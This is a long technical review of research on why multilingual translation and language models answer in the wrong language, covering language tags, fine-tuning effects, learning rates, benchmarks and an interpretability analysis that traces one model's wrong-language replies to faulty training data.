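If the tag's influence fades as it passes through the model, its position should matter. *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared four arrangements of language tags on two collections of talks, IWSLT17 and TED, and on the European Parliament proceedings.

| Tags | BLEU on trained directions, IWSLT17 | Off-target rate, IWSLT17 | Off-target rate, Parliament | Off-target rate, TED |
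|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag in the encoder | 32.3 | 9.2% | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Target tag in the decoder | 32.4 | 29.5% | 1.1% | 58.5% |
| Source and target tags in the encoder | 32.6 | 94.1% | 79.5% | 65.0% |
| Source tag in the encoder, target tag in the decoder | 32.4 | 48.9% | 2.3% | 77.0% |

On IWSLT17, the four models score nearly the same on the trained directions, so someone who tested only those might choose the one with a 94% off-target rate because its score is slightly higher. Adding a source tag usually made results worse. Wu and colleagues think the model confuses the two tags, since it gives them nearly equal weight. A source tag also explicitly labels the input language, which the shortcut relies on, so this result resembles the one with separate encoder vocabularies.

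*Efficient Inference for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) suggests why models often do badly when the target-language tag is in the decoder. The encoder then has no access to the tag, and in training every non-English input had an English output, so the encoder may start translating into English before the tag has any effect. Moving the tag from encoder to decoder lowered zero-shot BLEU from 13.5 to 5.4 in a model with six encoder and six decoder layers, and from 14.1 to 0.7 in one with twelve encoder and two decoder layers. The larger drop fits the explanation, because a deeper encoder does more of the translating.

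Putting the target-language tag in the encoder has a drawback too. *LCS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that with this setup, 38.7% of zero-shot translations on OPUS-100 came out in the source language and only 3.6% in English. With a source tag in the encoder and the target tag in the decoder, 0.4% were in the source language and 72.5% in English. Removing faulty training pairs reduced source-language output in the first setup from 38.7% to 2.5%, but reduced English output in the second only from 72.5% to 57.5%. Bad data therefore seems to cause most of the source-language output but not most of the English output. With the target tag in the decoder, the share of text in the right language also fell by about 20 percentage points over the course of a sentence, and was replaced by English.

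Sun and colleagues' language converter strategy keeps information about the target language out of the lower encoder layers. In the top two of six layers, it adds the target language's vector to every token's vector, so the signal no longer depends on one tag at the start. It also places a target tag in the decoder, and it adds no parameters. On OPUS-100, it raised the share of translations in the right language from 44.4% to 85.4%. On the cleaned data, it reached 86.7%, compared with 81.6% for the ordinary encoder tag, so much of its advantage comes from reducing the harm done by faulty pairs.

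The remaining 13% to 15% probably overstates the true error rate. When Zhang and colleagues translated through English on OPUS-100, using a separate model for each language pair, the language detector classified only 84.9% of the results as being in the right language. Those models had been trained directly to write in their target languages, so many of the failures may come from the detector or from noisy data.

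### Filling in the missing directions

The most reliable fix is to give the model examples of the translation directions it lacks, which back-translation generates. For an English–German training pair, the software translates the German sentence into another language, such as French, then trains the model to translate that French back into the original German. The French may be poor, but the model now has examples of French input with German output.

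Zhang and colleagues back-translated during training, with a randomly chosen language for each example, because preparing data in advance for 9,702 directions would have taken a great deal of computation. The share of zero-shot translations in the right language rose from 36.0% to 86.1%, while scores on the trained directions fell by about 0.5 BLEU. Without back-translation, a version with four times as many layers and extra components for each language reached only 47.9%.

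Chen and colleagues prepared their artificial pairs in advance and cut the off-target rate from 29% to 1%. This took 24 GPU-days and almost doubled the training time, and BLEU for translation out of English fell from 24.8 to 23.4. Back-translation is less useful than the other fixes for explaining why the fault occurs, because it turns zero-shot directions into trained ones and would probably work under any of the explanations above.

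Decoder pretraining takes less computation and gives more evidence about the cause. Before the normal training, Gu and colleagues trained the decoder for 20,000 steps on the same data, with zeros in place of the encoder's vectors. The decoder could then use only the tag and the words already written, so it had to learn which language goes with which tag. On the United Nations documents, average zero-shot BLEU rose from 15.0 to 30.6, and the trained directions improved slightly. The shortcut still fitted the later training data equally well, but a model that had already learned to use the tag was less likely to adopt it. What a model learns first can therefore affect which rule it ends up using when two rules fit the data equally well.

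### Newer translation models

A more recent method blocks the decoder's direct access to the source. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) uses a decoder-only model, which processes the source and the translation as one sequence, without a separate encoder. The method inserts copies of the target-language tag, called registers, between the source and the translation, one for each source token. The registers can attend to the source tokens, but the translation can attend only to the registers and its own earlier tokens. All information about the source therefore has to pass through positions marked with the target language.

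The paper also retested earlier fixes on EC-40, the collection that Tan and Monz built, which pairs English with 40 languages:

| Model | Off-target rate, 12 layers | Off-target rate, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder, no fix | 48.4% | 26.7% |
| With language-specific tokens | 43.0% | 21.7% |
| With the language converter | 22.4% | 23.5% |
| Decoder-only, no fix | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| With registers | 4.7% | 3.7% |

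The language-specific tokens and the language converter helped much less here than in the papers that introduced them, so their effects seem to depend heavily on the data and the model. The paper reports that registers cut the rate from 48.4% to 4.7%, but some of that drop comes from switching to a decoder-only model. Among decoder-only models, the drop is from 22.2% to 4.7%. Adding registers without blocking access to the source raised the rate to 32.1%, so the blocking is essential. This again suggests that the decoder's direct use of the source is part of the problem. Training with registers takes 1.34 times as long as training an ordinary decoder-only model.

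Large dedicated translation models now rarely have this fault. The same paper reports off-target rates near zero for its own MITRE models and for M2M and NLLB, two families of models from Meta. All of them trained on many pairs without English. The training data didn't have to cover every pair. MITRE's covered 194 of 552 possible directions, and M2M's covered about 2,200 of 9,900. This is probably because "write English unless the input is English" no longer fits the data once French inputs are paired with outputs in several languages.

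Pretraining on many languages doesn't give the same protection. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual pretrained model, on OPUS-100 with a source tag in the encoder and a target tag in the decoder. Only 5.1% of its zero-shot translations were in the right language, compared with 14.1% for a model trained from scratch with the same tags. When they fine-tuned mBART with the language converter instead, the figure was 86.1%. Both mBART models had the same pretraining, so the difference came from the fine-tuning.

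## When is fine-tuning itself the cause?

Fine-tuning can also cause wrong-language output in a model whose pretraining favoured the right language. The usual concern is that pretraining causes the problem.

### Spanish questions, English answers

Google trained its mT5 model to fill in gaps of a few words in web text from 101 languages. The *mT5* paper then fine-tuned the model to answer questions, using English passages, each with a question whose answer is a short phrase in the passage. It tested the model on passages and questions in other languages, where the model should also have copied a phrase from the passage.

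On the English questions, T5, an earlier English-only model of the same design, always answered with a phrase from the passage. In other languages, mT5 often didn't. The researchers called an answer "illegal" if it did not appear exactly in the passage. Some illegal answers differed from the passage only in how a character was encoded, and some had a different grammatical ending, which native speakers sometimes preferred. The others were partly or wholly in English, like the "six years" for "seis años" mentioned earlier. Mistakes of this last kind occurred in all five sizes of the model and in every test language. In the two smallest, Small and Base, at least half of the illegal answers in each language contained some English.

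The model sometimes translated a whole phrase, such as "the Second World War" for "Zweiten Weltkrieg". More often it wrote a token or two of English and then returned to the right language. One answer began with "New" and gave the rest of "New England Patriots" in Chinese characters. Another was the Russian word for chloroplast, with the first half in Latin letters and the second half in Cyrillic. In the translation systems described earlier, a wrong-language token tended to lead to more. Here the model may have recovered because it could still copy from the passage.

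English fine-tuning data is consistent with both "copy the answer from the passage" and "write the answer in English", because the two rules give the same output for an English passage. The same kind of ambiguity caused the translation models' errors.

The researchers blamed the lack of non-English answers in fine-tuning, so for every 100 question-answering examples, they mixed in one example of the original gap-filling task, in any of the 101 languages. They also made the languages more equal. In pretraining, the probability of drawing an example from language L was

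p(L) ∝ |L|^α

where |L| is the amount of text in that language. With α = 0.3, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another came up about eight times as often. For the mixed-in examples they lowered α to 0.1, so it came up only twice as often.

The rate of illegal answers fell by more than 70% in the two smallest models. If lingering effects of pretraining had caused the English answers, more training on the pretraining task should not have helped, although the new mix contained a smaller share of English. The 70% covers all illegal answers, so English answers alone may have fallen by more or less than that.

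Chirkova and Nikoulina found that the pretrained mT5 outputs nothing by default when its input has no gaps to fill. We therefore can't directly compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so the evidence has to come from changing how the model is fine-tuned.

### German fine-tuning, German output

English is a poor language for this test because it is also the most common language in mT5's pretraining data. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning mT5-Base to write titles for texts in German, then testing it on French and Spanish texts. The table gives a language detector's confidence, in percent, that the titles were in German and its confidence that they were in the language of the text.

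| Languages in fine-tuning | French texts: German | French texts: French | Spanish texts: German | Spanish texts: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 67.7 | 20.5 | 73.6 | 18.8 |
| German and English | 15.2 | 76.2 | 14.9 | 78.4 |
| German and Chinese | 9.8 | 88.2 | 11.2 | 86.4 |

Nothing in pretraining would lead a model to give a French text a German title. The wrong language matched the fine-tuning data, so this is some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can cause wrong-language output.

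Adding a second language mostly fixed the accidental translation, even though the model still saw no French or Spanish titles and the total number of examples stayed the same. The paper's abstract describes this as a 68% reduction, but the figure seems to be the percentage-point rise in the right-language score, from 20.5 to 88.2 for French.

Li and Murray explain the fault by how the model represents sentences. They averaged the encoder's vectors over the tokens of a sentence, then compared the average a for an English sentence with the average b for its translation:

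cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Fine-tuning on a single language made the model's representations of different languages more alike. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, rose steadily during training.

Identical representations across languages are useful for classification. "I am happy" and "Je suis content" should both get the label "positive", so a model that represents them identically can apply what it learned in English to French. But a summary of a French text should contain French words, and identical representations don't indicate which language to write in. The paper measures this difference by how often parallel examples share the correct output. The share is 100% for classification, but it was 0.13% for a set of summaries in five languages, where the shared output was mostly numbers and names.

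Across languages, greater similarity was associated with better performance on two classification tasks (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91) and weakly associated with worse performance on three writing tasks (−0.33 to −0.39). The similarity did not rise as high when the model was trained on two languages.

That doesn't show that the similarity caused the wrong-language output, because adding a second language also changes which rules fit the data. If all the examples are in German, the model could learn either "always write German" or "write in the language of the input." Adding Chinese examples rules out the first. This alone could explain the improvement, and the lower similarity could be a side effect. Under both explanations, the problem lies in the fine-tuning.

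### The size of the training steps

The learning rate matters as well as the fine-tuning data, because a higher rate moves the model further from its pretrained weights at each step. Chirkova and Nikoulina fine-tuned mT5 and other multilingual models on English summarization and question answering, at learning rates that mostly differed by factors of ten. At very low and very high rates, the models didn't learn even the English task. Among the rates at which they did learn it, the higher ones made the models answer in English when the input was in another language, and the lower ones almost eliminated this problem.

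The final learning rate for mT5-Base was 0.0001. mT5-Large sometimes still wrote English at that rate, so its rate was lowered to 0.00001. With these settings, and after some earlier training on continuing text in the test languages, 99.7% of the Base model's summaries and 99.8% of the Large model's were in the right language. For question answering, the figures were 92.9% and 94.7%. Models trained on translated answers in the test languages reached only 95.3% and 96.7%, so much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from the language detector, which struggles with short answers.

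The mT5 researchers used a learning rate of 0.001, which may partly explain why they saw so much English, although their batch size and other settings also differed.

A high learning rate usually gave slightly better results on English inputs, but on foreign inputs it seems to have damaged more than the choice of language. To check whether the English answers to those inputs were otherwise good, Chirkova and Nikoulina translated the outputs from the rate that worked best for English into the language of the input. For mT5-Base, the translated summaries scored 4.0 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human one. Summaries from the lower rate, which needed no translation, scored 7.7. In question answering, the translated outputs scored 46.2 and those from the lower rate scored 58.6. Translation introduces some errors of its own, which may explain part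 of the gap.

Learning rates that were too low caused a different fault. mT5 began some of its French summaries with a placeholder token that marks a gap in the pretraining task, and occasionally wrote only a fragment of a sentence. Both behaviors were left over from pretraining. As the rate rose, they disappeared, then stray English words appeared, and finally whole answers in English, because fine-tuning had changed the model too much and replaced its ability to follow the input language with a habit of writing English.

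A low learning rate isn't always enough, though. Li and Murray used 0.00007, slightly below the rate that worked for mT5-Base here, and still got mostly German titles. They trained on a different task, for ten passes over 10,000 German examples. The safe rate seems to depend on the data and the length of training, so developers can't simply reuse a rate from another experiment.

### Base models and their chat versions

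These models are small, and each learned one task. Chatbots go through much more varied fine-tuning, and some can be compared with their base models. Marchisio and colleagues tested four base models and their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that called for an answer in the same language. The table gives the line-level pass rates in percent. The six languages are Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

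| Model | Base, six languages | Tuned, six languages | Base, all 15 languages | Tuned, all 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |

Cohere's fine-tuning made its Command models much more reliable at answering in the right language, but after Meta's fine-tuning, Llama almost never answered in these six languages. The base Llama 2 model continued Korean text in Korean 100% of the time, even though its pretraining text was mostly English. The fine-tuned model answered in Korean 0% of the time.

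The damage varied by language. Llama 2's score for Spanish fell only from 98.0% to 95.7%. Llama 3 still scored 95.5% in Portuguese but dropped from 96.9% to 31.0% in German, which is closer to English than Portuguese is, so similarity to English doesn't explain which languages kept high scores. The fine-tuning data may have contained some Spanish and Portuguese, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

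The earlier finding that base models are prone to language confusion comes from Cohere's models and doesn't hold for Meta's. Even for Cohere's, the finding arises partly because base models continue a prompt instead of answering it. Marchisio and colleagues report that the Command R base model often translated a non-English prompt. The benchmark counts an English translation as a failure, although the model may have treated the prompt as the first half of a translation exercise.

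The opposite error is also possible. If a base model follows a Korean question with five more Korean questions, the benchmark counts a pass. The 98.5% for Llama 2 therefore shows that the base model strongly tended to stay in the language of the prompt, but not how often it answered the prompt, correctly or otherwise. The pretraining prior is this kind of tendency, so it can't explain why the tuned model switched to English.

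### Retraining one base model

Meta's and Cohere's models differ in many ways besides the languages of their fine-tuning data. For a fairer test, Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the Command R base model in several ways. They trained one version on English instructions and responses, then preference-tuned it on English pairs. For another, they used data that was 90% English in the supervised stage and 50% English in the preference stage. Most of the non-English data was machine-translated.

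| Version of Command R base | Same language as prompt: lines | Same language as prompt: words | English prompt, other language requested: lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| No fine-tuning, five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| English supervised fine-tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| The same, then English preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual supervised fine-tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
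| The same, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

When the answer should be in the language of the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on English data alone lowered the line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, and English preference tuning lowered it further. Supervised fine-tuning with 10% of the data in other languages raised the rate from 86.2% to 98.3%. All the versions started from the same pretrained weights, so the gap of about 20 points between the two supervised versions comes from the fine-tuning.

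The drop from 86.2% probably understates the harm from English-only data, because the untuned model lost points by translating prompts. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untuned model scored 99.0%. None of the examples were in the language of the test question, so the model couldn't copy their language. But each paired a question with an answer in the same language, so they may have shown the model that it should answer in the question's language, as well as what the task was. Either way, the untuned model could write in the right language nearly every time without any change to its weights.

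English-only fine-tuning lowered Command R's score by about eight points over 15 languages, while Meta's fine-tuning lowered Llama 2's by 49. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that English-centred tuning probably explains Llama's scores. Their experiment supports the claim that such tuning lowers scores, but it didn't produce a drop as large as Llama's. Meta may have trained for longer or with a higher learning rate. Both would fit the mT5 results, but the experiment didn't vary them.

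The last column shows that the same English-only training that made the model worse at matching the language of a prompt made it much better at obeying an explicit request for another language. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, the base model almost never complied, and English fine-tuning raised its score from 1.1% to 78.3%. The base model's problem here was a failure to follow the instruction. Training on English instructions fixed much of that, and adding other languages to the supervised data made no further difference.

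Fine-tuning also seems to have had a smaller side effect. Word scores fell in every tuned version, including the multilingual ones, so stray English words became more common even as whole lines in the wrong language became rare. The comparison is rough because the word check skips responses that failed the line check, and the versions failed on different prompts.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

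Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that early versions sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. This is harder to explain than a model drifting into English after English training. In one example, a user sent a distressed late-night message in English, and the model replied in Russian.

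To find out why, Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token and passes on to later layers. They read the activations of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, in two ways.

One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a few components, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature, which made words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely, became active at the sixth word of the message, before any direct sign that the user spoke Russian.

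The other tool was an activation oracle, a copy of Claude that the researchers fine-tuned to take an activation as input and describe it in plain text. At the sixth word, its description already mentioned Russian. Four words later, it described "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". This oracle wrote free descriptions rather than answering questions, so nobody could have prompted it with the idea of Russian.

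In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described how to train a tool of this kind. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor, written R here, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

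‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training rewards informative descriptions. The researchers measured success as the share of the variation between activations that the reconstruction captures. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage in which the copies learned from ordinary text summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

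Both documents cover five conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers searched the descriptions at each token for language names. In every conversation, the language of the eventual reply came up persistently, well before the model started writing in it, while other foreign languages hardly came up. The activation oracle in the system card was probably an early version of the natural language autoencoder, since both write free-form descriptions and the results match. The two reports should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

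The researchers also tested whether the word "vodka" in the message had prompted the Russian reply. When they replaced it with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. This agrees with the timing of the readings, because a language model processes text from left to right and a word can't affect the activations before it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. General themes were more often correct than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often correct than those that did not. The inferred language is a general theme and recurs over several tokens. The researchers also warn that the verbaliser's descriptions could include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. A sparse autoencoder is less able to add such inferences because it is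 much simpler, and it gave the same reading in the Russian example.

However, the model switched language in all five of the sampled conversations. Without similar readings from conversations that stayed in English, it isn't clear how often the model inferred a foreign native language and still replied in English.

### The faulty examples

In the early readings, the model seemed to search English prompts for signs of the user's "real" language, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked what kind of training would reward that. They suspected that the supervised fine-tuning data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

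Fine-tuning data that pairs translated questions with untranslated answers would teach a model to reply in the wrong language. Suppose a Russian question has been translated into slightly awkward English, but its answer is still in Russian. The training loss is lower if the model gives Russian tokens a high probability, so the model has to infer from the English text that the answer will be in Russian and not, say, Korean. Any trace of Russian grammar or phrasing in the translation helps. Once the model has learned to use these traces, it can answer in Russian when someone who has never spoken Russian uses similar phrasing.

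Even a small number of faulty examples could have a large effect on some prompts. Let f be the share of English prompts in the data that have a foreign-language response, and suppose that a certain cue is r times as common in those prompts as in the others. A model that has learned these frequencies will give a foreign-language response the probability

P(foreign response | cue) = f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

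If one prompt in 1,000 is faulty and the cue is 100 times as common in faulty prompts as in the rest, a prompt containing the cue has about a 9% chance of being faulty. If the cue is only ten times as common, the chance is about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the fault could be rare overall and still frequent for people who write in a particular way.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this data as the cause. The technical paper more cautiously treats the discovery as support for the hypothesis. Neither reports an experiment in which retraining the model without the faulty examples stopped the switching. Wang and colleagues did run that experiment for translation systems, so their evidence that faulty data was the cause is stronger in that respect. The Claude case has a different strength because the researchers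 predicted an unusual kind of error in the data before they found it.

### Matching the cases to the explanations

The three candidate explanations were a pretraining prior that returns, a bias from the fine-tuning data, and faulty examples.

| Case | Wrong output | Best-supported explanation | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, fine-tuned on English | English | Fine-tuning bias | The model can't do the task before fine-tuning |
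| mT5, fine-tuned on German | German | Fine-tuning bias | It is unclear why a second language helps so much |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3, tuned | Mostly English | Fine-tuning bias | The content of Meta's fine-tuning data |
| Command R base, no fine-tuning | Often a translation of the prompt | Pretraining prior, weakly | Five examples in the prompt nearly remove the fault |
| Command R base, English-only tuning | Lines in the wrong language | Fine-tuning bias | The effect is much smaller than in Llama |
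| Claude Opus 4.6, early versions | Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish | Faulty examples in fine-tuning | No retraining without the examples |

The Claude case is the hardest to explain as a return to pretraining behaviour. English text on the web usually continues in English, so a base model would be unlikely to follow an English message with a Russian reply. Claude probably learned to recognise a Russian speaker's English during pretraining, but the habit of then replying in Russian appears to come from the fine-tuning data.

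A biased dataset needs a different repair from a faulty one. In English-only data, every example is correct but other languages are missing, so developers have to add them. Adding more languages would not have corrected the faulty Claude examples.

Fine-tuning does not always override earlier training. The placeholder tokens in mT5's summaries are one counterexample, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report another, unrelated to language choice. They trained models to take an activation and reproduce the text that came just before it, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about activations. On one test, the models trained on two or three million sequences in the first task tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

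## Why does training for the right language fail in new situations?

A model trained on thousands of correct examples can still answer in the wrong language when the request changes slightly. This often happens because the model could predict the training answers without using the instruction that named the language. Reasoning models can also fail because their training may reward only the final answer, without constraining the language of the reasoning.

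### Language models fine-tuned to translate

In *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*, Zan, Shen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA to translate, using plain English instructions such as "Translate the following sentences from German to English." Each of the 51,000 training pairs matched English with either German or Chinese. They then tested the model on ten translation directions that weren't in the training data. The table gives off-target rates in percent for six of them, including results from an extra training stage explained below.

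| Direction | No fine-tuning | Translation fine-tuning | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 82.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| English to Czech | 99.5 | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| English to Ukrainian | 97.6 | 83.5 | 15.4 |
| English to Japanese | 98.6 | 96.9 | 88.6 |
| German to French | 89.0 | 93.8 | 1.2 |
| French to German | 98.1 | 99.5 | 2.2 |
| Average of all ten | 83.0 | 41.9 | 12.0 |

The paper's introduction gives the rate for German to French as 99.5%, but its results table lists 93.8% for German to French and 99.5% for French to German.

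The failure from French to German is more informative because the model had learned to translate English into German. Czech never appeared in the fine-tuning data, yet about 78% of English-to-Czech translations were in Czech. So the model handled a new output language better than a new combination of input and output languages. This fits a shortcut that translation models learn when trained from scratch, which is to write English unless the input is English. The shortcut doesn't explain the failures from English into Ukrainian and Japanese. Zan and colleagues suspect that the Japanese failures occur because LLaMA's vocabulary represents non-Western languages poorly.

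Fine-tuning seems to have replaced one kind of wrong output with another. The untuned model also failed on 98.1% of French-to-German translations, but the outputs' score on BLEURT, which uses a neural network to compare a translation's meaning with that of a human translation, fell from 38.2 to 21.5 after fine-tuning. The off-target rate doesn't show which language the model wrote in. Even a count of English outputs wouldn't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused them, because English was the most common language in both LLaMA's pretraining and this fine-tuning.

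With five worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model still produced 99.8% of its French-to-German translations in the wrong language. Five examples had nearly eliminated this problem in the untuned Command R model, so this fine-tuning may also have made the model less responsive to its prompt.

### Training on wrong instructions

The extra stage makes the instruction necessary. Zan and colleagues took a training example, such as a German sentence with its English translation, and swapped the instruction for a different one, such as a request to translate English into Chinese. The model then incurs a penalty if it gives the English translation a high probability. For an input x, its translation y, the correct instruction c and a wrong instruction w, the loss is

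L = −log P(y | c, x) − α log(1 − P(y | w, x))

with α = 0.05.

A model that ignores the instruction gives y the same probability p in both terms of the loss. The lowest loss it can reach is about 0.20, at p = 0.95. A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero by making y likely after the correct instruction and unlikely after the wrong one. In ordinary fine-tuning, using the instruction doesn't lower the loss on German inputs, because their output in the training data is always English.

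The stage took 100 steps with a batch size of eight. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on talks that paired English with German, Chinese and Korean. When the model translated between those three languages, the off-target rate was 92.5%. The extra stage cut it to 0.3%, and about 60 steps were enough. Across the two experiments, average BLEU on the trained directions fell only slightly, from 20.0 to 19.7.

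The extra stage teaches the model only that English is wrong when the instruction asks for Chinese, without showing it a correct German-to-Chinese translation. The model must therefore already have been able to write Chinese from a German input, but lacked a strong enough link between the instruction and the output language. Its translations were still poor after the penalty, as average BLEU between the three languages rose from 0.9 to only 6.1.

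### Prompt format and model size

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as an extra training stage. In *Towards Boosting Many-to-Many Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ALMA, a version of LLaMA 2 further pretrained on text in six languages. They trained it on English paired with Czech, German, Russian and Chinese, then tested it on the 12 translation directions between the four non-English languages.

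The experiments covered five prompt formats, two model sizes and two training methods. One method updates all the weights. The other, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.1% of the total. The table gives off-target rates in percent.

| Languages named in the prompt | 7B, all weights | 13B, all weights | 7B, LoRA | 13B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
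| Target, before the sentence | 5.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Target, after the sentence | 0.1 | 16.6 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Source and target, before the sentence | 92.3 | 60.8 | 11.1 | 66.1 |
| Source before, target after | 1.4 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 87.2 |
| The same, plus a full instruction | 2.7 | 38.1 | 3.1 | 51.0 |

When all of the 7B model's weights were trained, every format scored 31.6 or 31.7 BLEU on the trained directions, including the format that failed on 92.3% of the new directions. As with the language tags in older systems, scores on the trained directions did not predict failure on new ones.

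The format that names both languages before the sentence does badly in three of the four columns. It resembles the tag arrangement that Wu and colleagues found worst in models trained from scratch. Naming the source language may encourage the same shortcut here, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B model did well with two other formats that also name the source.

The larger model had a higher off-target rate in eight of the ten comparisons, although it translated better in the trained directions. Zan and colleagues found the opposite with LLaMA, where the rate fell from 92.5% at 7 billion parameters to 70.1% at 13 billion. Size alone evidently doesn't fix the problem, and neither paper explains why the results differ.

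LoRA didn't consistently reduce wrong-language output, as it should have if large changes to the pretrained weights were the cause. It cut the worst 7B result from 92.3% to 11.1%, but raised one of the 13B results from 12.8% to 87.2%. More varied instructions didn't reliably help either. When Gao and colleagues picked a format at random for each training example, the fully trained 13B model's zero-shot BLEU fell from 15.2 to 12.0. Adding 52,000 general instructions lowered it to 10.0, though the same addition helped the LoRA version.

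A different kind of training worked for all the formats. The model predicted the English translation of a Chinese sentence twice, once from the Chinese and once from the English translation itself, and the training penalised any difference between the two sets of predictions. This raised the fully trained 13B model's zero-shot BLEU from 15.2 to 23.7 with the full-instruction prompt. A plausible reason is that the model's predictions came to depend less on the input language, the cue the shortcut uses.

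Gao and colleagues' best rates are far below Zan and colleagues' 92.5%, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of prompts alone, because ALMA was trained on much more non-English text before fine-tuning and its fine-tuning data paired English with more languages.

### English prompts that ask for another language

General chatbots usually comply with a request like "Respond in French" when the task is simple, but less often when it is complicated. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, Marchisio and colleagues measured line-level pass rates for GPT-4o of 97.4% and 97.6% on the two sets of simple English prompts and 82.1% on the complex prompts. Llama 3.1 fell from 85.3% and 91.0% to 67.7%, and the original Command R fell from 75.6% and 89.7% to 39.0%.

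The complex prompts have a median length of 159 words, compared with 15 and 18 for the simple sets. But the researchers found no clear pattern when they sorted prompts into three groups by length, so they attribute the drop to complexity.

Some of the failures may also come from the scoring. One complex prompt includes an English text and asks the model to extract the statistical techniques it mentions, write fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text, all in Turkish. A good Turkish answer might quote the text, but a single line of quoted English would make it fail.

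The position of the language request also matters. Command R answered in the requested language about 85% of the time when the request was a separate sentence at the start or end of the prompt, but only 69% of the time when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Adding one example conversation raised the lower rate to 80.6%, even though the request in the example was a separate sentence. The model could therefore often write in the requested language but didn't reliably detect the request.

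The Llama models' failures were mostly in English, so here too the wrong language can't distinguish a pretraining prior from a fine-tuning bias.

### Prompts that mix languages

*OLA* tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on prompts that mix Korean and English without stating the reply language. The models used too little English in their replies. If they simply fell back on English when unsure, they would have used too much. People often write such prompts. Only 45 of the 335 real Korean–English chatbot conversations that the researchers examined stated the reply language.

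In the simpler half of the test, one language supplies the grammar and the other a few nouns, as in an English question about why people do "워밍업 세트" (warm-up sets) before exercise. Native speakers judged which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept only prompts on which at least two speakers agreed. When the grammar was Korean, the models answered in Korean more than 99% of the time. When it was English, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 21.7%. With Chinese nouns in an English sentence, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. The same thing happened with Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script isn't the only cause.

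In the harder half, the instruction is in one language and the text it applies to is in another. A Korean speaker who pastes in an English article and asks for a summary probably wants it in Korean, but someone who asks for edits to an English draft wants English. Pass rates on this half were between 57.9% and 68.0%. All the models scored close to 100% when the prompt stated the reply language, so they had trouble choosing the language, not writing in it.

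The models seem to choose the answer language partly by superficial cues. In the English sentences with Korean nouns, a larger share of Korean letters made a Korean answer more likely, and so did a Korean final word. The first word had no comparable effect. Asking the models to reason about the language before answering often led to more errors. Over 92% of the answers were in the language the models had chosen while reasoning, so most of the errors came from that choice.

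To see where the lean towards Korean came from, the researchers compared base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning made Korean answers more common and lowered the pass rate when the right answer was English. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers partly reversed this. The wrong answers therefore don't look like a return to English-dominated pretraining. They also aren't all in the main fine-tuning language, since they appeared in Korean, Chinese and Indonesian. The researchers suggest that training examples with mixed-language prompts mostly have non-English responses. A model could learn from such data to reply in Korean whenever a prompt contains any Korean.

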